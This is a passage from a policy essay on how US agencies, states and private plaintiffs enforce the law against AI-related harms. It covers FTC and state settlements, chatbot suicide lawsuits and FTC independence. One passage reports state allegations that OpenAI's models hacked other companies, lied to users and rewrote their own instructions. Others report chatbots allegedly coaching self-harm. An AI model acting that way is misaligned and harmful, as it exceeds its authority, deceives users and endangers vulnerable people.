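The FTC's settlement did more for other customers. The order, made final in January 2025, bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence, and requires it to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* gives the price of two months' subscription as $36, so the $193,000 settlement would refund roughly 5,400 payments. DoNotPay, which did not admit liability, said the complaint concerned only "a few hundred customers" out of millions. The sum is generous if that is right, but small if most subscribers over those three years relied on the claims.

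### Workado and Cox Media Group

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate across all types of text. The tool was trained or fine-tuned on academic writing, but customers mostly submitted marketing copy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the tool correctly classified non-academic AI-generated text only about 53% of the time in testing.

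The complaint alleged deception because Workado had no adequate evidence for its accuracy figure. The final order came in August 2025, four months after the complaint. Workado must have evidence for any future accuracy claim, publish a description of it, and email eligible customers about the settlement. It did not have to pay anything. The order provides nothing for writers whose work the detector misclassified, although a false accusation of using AI could harm a writer more than a wasted subscription harms a customer.

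Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" service barely involved AI. From 2023, the company sold it to small businesses as a way to identify likely buyers from conversations picked up by the buyers' phones and televisions. One pitch, quoted in The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026), read "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." The FTC alleged that the service did not use voice data and that Cox and its partners were reselling email lists from data brokers at a markup.

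Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and two marketing firms $25,000 each, which the FTC will use to repay the small businesses that bought the service. None of the three admitted wrongdoing, and Cox said it had relied on a vendor's materials. The final orders date from August 26, 2026, about two years after the companies stopped selling the service or largely wound it down, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026). The orders last twenty years and require the companies to keep any evidence that contradicts their advertising claims. This requirement is useful because the FTC can ask to see the evidence, and a customer suing for a refund would be unlikely to win a similar one.

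Of these eight FTC cases, six concern false advertising and only Rite Aid concerns people harmed by decisions based on an AI system's output. Rytr fits neither group neatly, because the FTC objected to what the tool could produce for its users. The list is incomplete, but adding other cases would probably not change the proportions much. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme*, for example, describes a similar action against Click Profit, which advertised an "AI supercomputer" for running online shops.

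The imbalance exists because unfairness requires much more proof than deception. In a deception case the FTC can compare an advertisement with the product, and the company often has no evidence to offer in reply. The advertising cases are worth bringing, but they reveal little about how the agency would handle a large number of complaints about AI systems that reject job applicants or give dangerous advice.

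### Two state settlements

In September 2024 Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) describes it as the first settlement of its kind over generative AI. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output.

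Pieces had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised error rate was per summary, no more than about 54 would contain a severe error. But the rate could also be per sentence or per fact, and people could reasonably disagree about what counts as severe. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged under the state's consumer protection act that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals.

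The settlement mostly addresses this ambiguity. Pieces must explain what its measurements mean and how it calculates them. Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that it can instead hire an independent auditor to assess its products. Pieces must also tell customers about the data or models used in training, the product's known limitations and the kinds of misuse that could harm patients. These duties last five years, although The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* cites Pieces as saying that the attorney general can agree to end them after one.

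Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) reports that Pieces paid no penalties, though Texas law allowed up to $10,000 per violation. The state also released its claims over the advertised rates. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* quotes the company calling Paxton's press release "wholly inconsistent with" the agreement, which Pieces said did not mention safety. Hospitals would probably most like to know whether the advertised error rate was accurate, but no court decided that because the case settled.

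Massachusetts's settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025 is closer to Rite Aid, because it concerned the decisions themselves. The attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, alleged under consumer protection and fair lending law that Earnest had not adequately tested its automated lending models for discrimination. She also alleged that one model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay the state $2.5 million, test its models and set up internal oversight of them. Rejected applicants could hardly have discovered the problem alone, since a rejection letter does not show how a model treats other people. But the payment went to the state, so an applicant who wanted compensation would still have to bring her own claim.

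### Chatbots

Chatbots offer the most direct comparison, because families and states have sued over similar harms. The families went first.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of the role-playing chatbot service Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sought damages for negligence, product liability and violations of Florida's consumer protection act, among other grounds. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the parties, including Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

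The 2025 ruling gave other courts and other families' lawyers a reasoned decision on whether such claims can proceed, though it does not bind those courts. The FTC and state settlements described above produced no such decision. But because the private case settled without a trial, no jury decided whether the chatbot's design had contributed to the boy's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. They asked for damages and for changes to the product, such as age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In its answer to the complaint in November 2025, it denied responsibility and argued that Adam had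 misused the product. The lawsuit may have hastened the parental controls, but OpenAI was also under pressure from legislators and the press, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, about ten months after the Raines did. On October 14, eight more states followed: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in state courts under their consumer protection acts (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). By then OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

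The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and say the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants industry-wide policies. OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August, two months before the eight states sued, but the states say it is far from clear that the current product is any safer.

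The new suits also go beyond the families' cases. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes allegations that OpenAI's models hacked into other companies, lied to users and rewrote their own instructions. A hacked company could sue over its own losses, but ordinary users would struggle to show any. If the allegations are true, the public has an interest in stopping this conduct. No single plaintiff represents that interest very well, but a state can sue on the public's behalf.

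Private lawyers do not necessarily see the states as rivals. Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center represented Garcia, called the October suits "the most significant coordinated state action" yet against an AI company. The states have some reason for confidence, since nearly all of them shared in an $18 billion settlement with Meta that August. But the OpenAI suits are less than two months old. The Raines sued more than a year before the eight states did, and their claim for the loss of their son does not depend on how those cases turn out.

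## Whether agencies have the staff, money and consistency to do the job

Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million for fiscal 2026, and the agency has asked for $426.7 million for 2027, to cover both antitrust and consumer protection. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 1,183 posts, of which 583 are in consumer protection, including 145 support staff, and 71 are for privacy and identity protection. It has no separate line for AI, so a case about a hiring algorithm has to compete for staff with cases about robocalls and gym memberships.

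Even the FTC's full request would not add staff. The agency employed the equivalent of 1,224 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, slightly more than it is asking for now, and Congress has since given it more to do. Under the Take It Down Act, for example, it must pursue websites that fail to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. Cases are also getting more expensive. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that even consumer cases "that used to be not expensive" now need expert witnesses and terabytes of data. Proving that a lending model discriminates would surely need expert witnesses and that much data too.

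### What the FTC's staff produced

In fiscal 2025 the FTC filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court and nine administrative ones. That year its complaint database received more than 9.2 million reports of fraud, identity theft, unwanted calls and other problems, or about 188,000 for each new case.

This ratio is only a rough measure of whether the agency can keep up. One suit can cover millions of people, and many reports concern the same scam or a caller who can't be traced. Nearly 2,400 law enforcement users can search the database, so a report the FTC ignores may still lead to a case elsewhere. But people don't report harm they can't see. Few of the shoppers whom Rite Aid's software misidentified would have known to complain about face matching.

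In 2025, private lawyers filed 150 class actions under Illinois's biometric privacy law, even after the legislature had reduced what plaintiffs could win. By comparison, the FTC's 49 complaints covered the whole country and every kind of consumer problem. Many of the Illinois suits may have wasted the courts' time, but an agency of the FTC's size could not have brought the good ones in addition to its own cases.

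The FTC's money totals for the year look much better, almost entirely because of one case against Amazon. The agency obtained orders for more than $1.8 billion in redress and surrendered profits, and more than $1 billion in civil penalties. Amazon agreed at the end of the fiscal year to refund $1.5 billion and pay a $1 billion penalty over the way it signed people up for Prime. Without Amazon, the redress figure would be a little over $300 million and the penalties would probably be small. The case shows that a few hundred people can recover a great deal if they choose the right target, but it is weaker evidence of what they could do for the customers of a hundred smaller companies.

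Ferguson also told MLex that the administration's request of about $383 million for 2026 came when it was inheriting the previous administration's FTC, and was a sign that Republicans disliked the agency's direction. He took the larger request for 2027 as a sign that the administration now likes what the agency is doing. If he is right, the FTC's capacity depends partly on whether the White House approves of its cases.

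### The states

State enforcement is growing quickly. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security + AI Enforcement Report* (2026) counts 43 state actions on privacy, security and AI from January through April 2026, 12 of them on AI. The firm counted 31 in all of 2022. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 130.

Troutman Pepper Locke's count, however, includes investigations, sweeps of many companies at once, and published guidance as well as lawsuits, so an attorney general could add to the total by issuing an advisory about chatbots. The firm left out 37 robocall actions that North Carolina filed on a single day, which would have distorted the trend. Because the firm advises companies that attorneys general investigate, its description of the trend as "a wave" deserves more skepticism than its numbers. A tracker like this cannot show how many violations went unpursued or whether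 the companies involved behaved better afterwards.

The best evidence that states can take on a very large company is their August 2026 settlement with Meta over claims that Facebook and Instagram harmed and addicted children. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, values the settlement at up to $17.1 billion. Levy gives $18 billion and says it settles claims by nearly every state, so the higher figure may include states beyond the 29. Even the lower figure is about 45 times the FTC's annual budget. Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on both platforms.

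The states had to go to trial to get their $17 billion deal with Meta. They reached it in the middle of a test trial over whether Meta had hidden the harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* reports that a single legal team represented the 29 states. Sharing a team is a sensible way for small offices to split the cost of fighting a large company.

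But the Meta case concerned social media, and nearly three years passed between the states' suits in 2023 and the settlement. In that time an AI company may replace the model in dispute several times. *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm to Young Users* (Eastman, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the result a "weak payoff attempt". The settlement also left the private suits unresolved. Lawyers who read the agreement told The Information that it probably would not help Meta against the other claims over harm to young users (*Meta’s Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*).

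A small state can also win by itself. New Mexico has only about two million people, but in 2026 it persuaded a jury to impose $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for misleading the public about children's safety. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a judge added $567 million in August, bringing the total to $942 million. Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, which all have fewer people than New Mexico, are now suing OpenAI in their own courts. But filing a suit costs less than trying it, and none of the four has yet had to pay for a trial.

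### Hiring private lawyers, and asking for them

A state that cannot afford a long case can hire a private firm and pay it a share of the winnings. Many states did this in the 1990s to sue the tobacco companies. Texas did the same to sue Meta over face recognition under its biometric privacy law, which only the attorney general can enforce. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

Hiring private law firms on contingency largely solves the money problem, but it complicates the argument that public officials should enforce the law because they have no profit motive, since the lawyers doing much of the work do have one. The usual reply is that the attorney general still decides whom to sue and when to settle, and can drop a case that no longer serves the public. This distinguishes these cases from class actions, provided the office has enough experienced staff to supervise the firm, but the offices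 that most need outside help are probably the least able to supervise it.

Some attorneys general have asked for private enforcement instead. In 2018 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, warned legislators that his office would need substantially more resources because the state's new consumer privacy law gave people so little right to sue. The next year he backed a bill, SB 561, that would have let consumers sue over any violation of that law and abolished its cure period. The legislature did not pass it.

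Becerra's request would not have reduced his own powers, so he had little to lose by making it. Still, he ran one of the largest attorney general's offices in the country, and if he doubted that it could enforce one privacy law alone, smaller offices have more reason to worry. Becerra had wanted to abolish cure notices, but his successor, Rob Bonta, later presented them as a success. California's voters had chosen a different remedy for the staff shortage in 2020, when they approved a separate privacy agency.

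### Rytr

The Rytr case raises a different doubt about agency enforcement, since more money would not have changed the outcome. Rytr sold AI writing tools, including one that generated customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the reviews often contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed. Some subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews, and a few had generated tens of thousands.

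The FTC had two legal theories against Rytr, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. One was that the service was unfair because its only likely use was to help people post fake reviews. The other was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, or roughly, had given others the tools to deceive. The FTC did not allege that Rytr had lied to its own customers.

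The commissioners approved the complaint against Rytr by three votes to two, but voted unanimously for the other four cases in the same sweep, according to Insurance Journal. Melissa Holyoak dissented, writing that the complaint told developers they could be liable when others misused "an otherwise neutral product". Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, also dissented, arguing that the tool had lawful uses and that nobody had alleged Rytr knew of any deception. He also thought such cases could chill innovation and infringe free speech.

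Rytr settled anyway. The final order of December 2024 barred it for twenty years from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, undo those that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, a year after the order was issued, the commission, now chaired by Ferguson, voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside, with the company's consent.

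The FTC's reasons were that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation for no good purpose. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that condemning a technology because someone might misuse it was inconsistent with the law.

The 2024 majority argued that misuse was more than a possibility. A tool that invents details about a product is hard to use honestly, and there is unlikely to be an innocent reason for one account to generate tens of thousands of reviews. But a shopkeeper could use the same tool to draft sample text, and the complaint did not show that the reviews had misled anyone. Ferguson's objection about knowledge seems the strongest of the dissenters' points, and a court might well have accepted it.

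The case settled, so no court considered it. The FTC treated the facts as grounds for a twenty-year ban in 2024 and as no violation in 2025, and the main change in between was the commission's membership. Anyone designing a similar product has to guess which view will prevail after the next election. This weakens the claim that a single enforcer gives businesses clearer rules, at least where the enforcer makes its rules through settlements.

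### The president's control of the FTC

Changes like this may now come faster. The law that created the FTC gave commissioners some independence by letting the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter without relying on any of these grounds, and she sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

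The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning starts from the Constitution's grant of executive power to the president alone. The majority regarded the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, decide cases and sue companies as executive, and concluded that the people who use them must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from such dismissal for ninety years. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the history was far less clear and that Congress had relied on the old rule in designing dozens of agencies.

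The ruling lets the president remove commissioners of the other party. Its defenders can say that it makes the FTC more accountable, because voters can punish a president for what the agency does. But the agency can also lose commissioners who would publicly challenge its weak cases. In the Rytr case, Holyoak and Ferguson lost the vote in 2024, but they put the weaknesses of the complaint on the public record. The FTC now has two commissioners, both Republicans. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or a larger majority for some decisions, but warns that these rules could slow the agency down or stop it from acting at all.

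The ruling does not apply to state attorneys general. But if a law makes the FTC its only enforcer, the president now largely controls whether it is enforced.

### Colorado and the FTC pull in different directions

Two days after *Slaughter*, the FTC voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI. The proposal responded to a December 2025 presidential order that told the agency to address state laws requiring companies to alter "truthful outputs".

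The argument starts from ordinary deception law. AI companies advertise their systems as accurate and useful, so consumers reasonably expect a system to aim for the best answer it can give. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal may be deceiving them. Honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits generally don't count as deception. A company can avoid the problem by disclosing the other goal prominently, but disclosing it in the terms of service is not enough (Inside Privacy, 2026).

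The difficulty arises when a state law causes the steering. The FTC (2026) said Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's "ideological objectives". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC considered the new version of the law in its proposal but found that it "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one.

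Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and finds that it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The company may face a discrimination claim in Colorado if it leaves the rankings alone, but the FTC might regard an adjustment as deception if the company doesn't tell the employers who buy the software. Massachusetts required the lender Earnest to test its models for discrimination, but such tests are of little use unless the lender can change a model that fails.

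Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign on technology and civil liberties, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that a language model has no neutral, "accurate" version that a developer could return to, because training always involves choosing which answers to prefer. They say that letting the government judge those choices would violate the First Amendment. They also point out that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect, although it demands evidence from companies for their claims. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) told the FTC that any such statement must rest on an accurate understanding of how AI models work.

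The proposal's claim to override state law looks weak. A policy statement does not have the force of law, and the FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly displace state law. The FTC argues instead that the two conflict. But if a prominent disclosure cures the deception, a company can comply with both by adjusting its software for Colorado and telling its customers.

The comment period for the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed. The proposal may still matter before any court rules on it, because a cautious company might prefer not to test its legal theory.

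Colorado's experience also shows a risk of having only one enforcer. In April 2026 the U.S. Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to the state's original AI act, and three days later a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce it until he had finished writing rules and the court had issued a decision. According to PPC Land, the order also covers legislation amending the act, though the replacement act might not count as an amendment. Because only the attorney general can enforce the AI duties in either act, a single order against him is enough to suspend enforcement statewide.

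### Elections and courts

Party differences also affect which states sue. Of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, as does Florida, which sued in June. Republican offices may just have moved first, and the pattern may not last. Newsroom America reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI over safety and privacy, and a group that large has to include both parties.

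People who favour agency enforcement can fairly reply that it should vary somewhat with politics. Voters in 43 states elect their attorney general, so they can choose someone who promises a tougher line on chatbots. They have no such say over class action lawyers. An official who drops a weak case may also be doing the job well, and the Rytr reversal is a plausible example. But elections give a rejected job applicant little influence, because the applicant has only one vote and the attorney general's record on hiring software will seldom decide the result.

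Private suits are also inconsistent. Judges in New York and Illinois have disagreed over what private plaintiffs can claim under their states' laws, and payments in the Illinois biometric settlements varied widely from case to case.

Appeals courts can settle disagreements over the law, as the Seventh Circuit did for federal courts in Illinois, but there is no similar way to appeal an agency's decision not to act against a company. That decision matters less where people can still sue. For example, California is not among the nine states suing OpenAI, but the Raines could still bring their case there.
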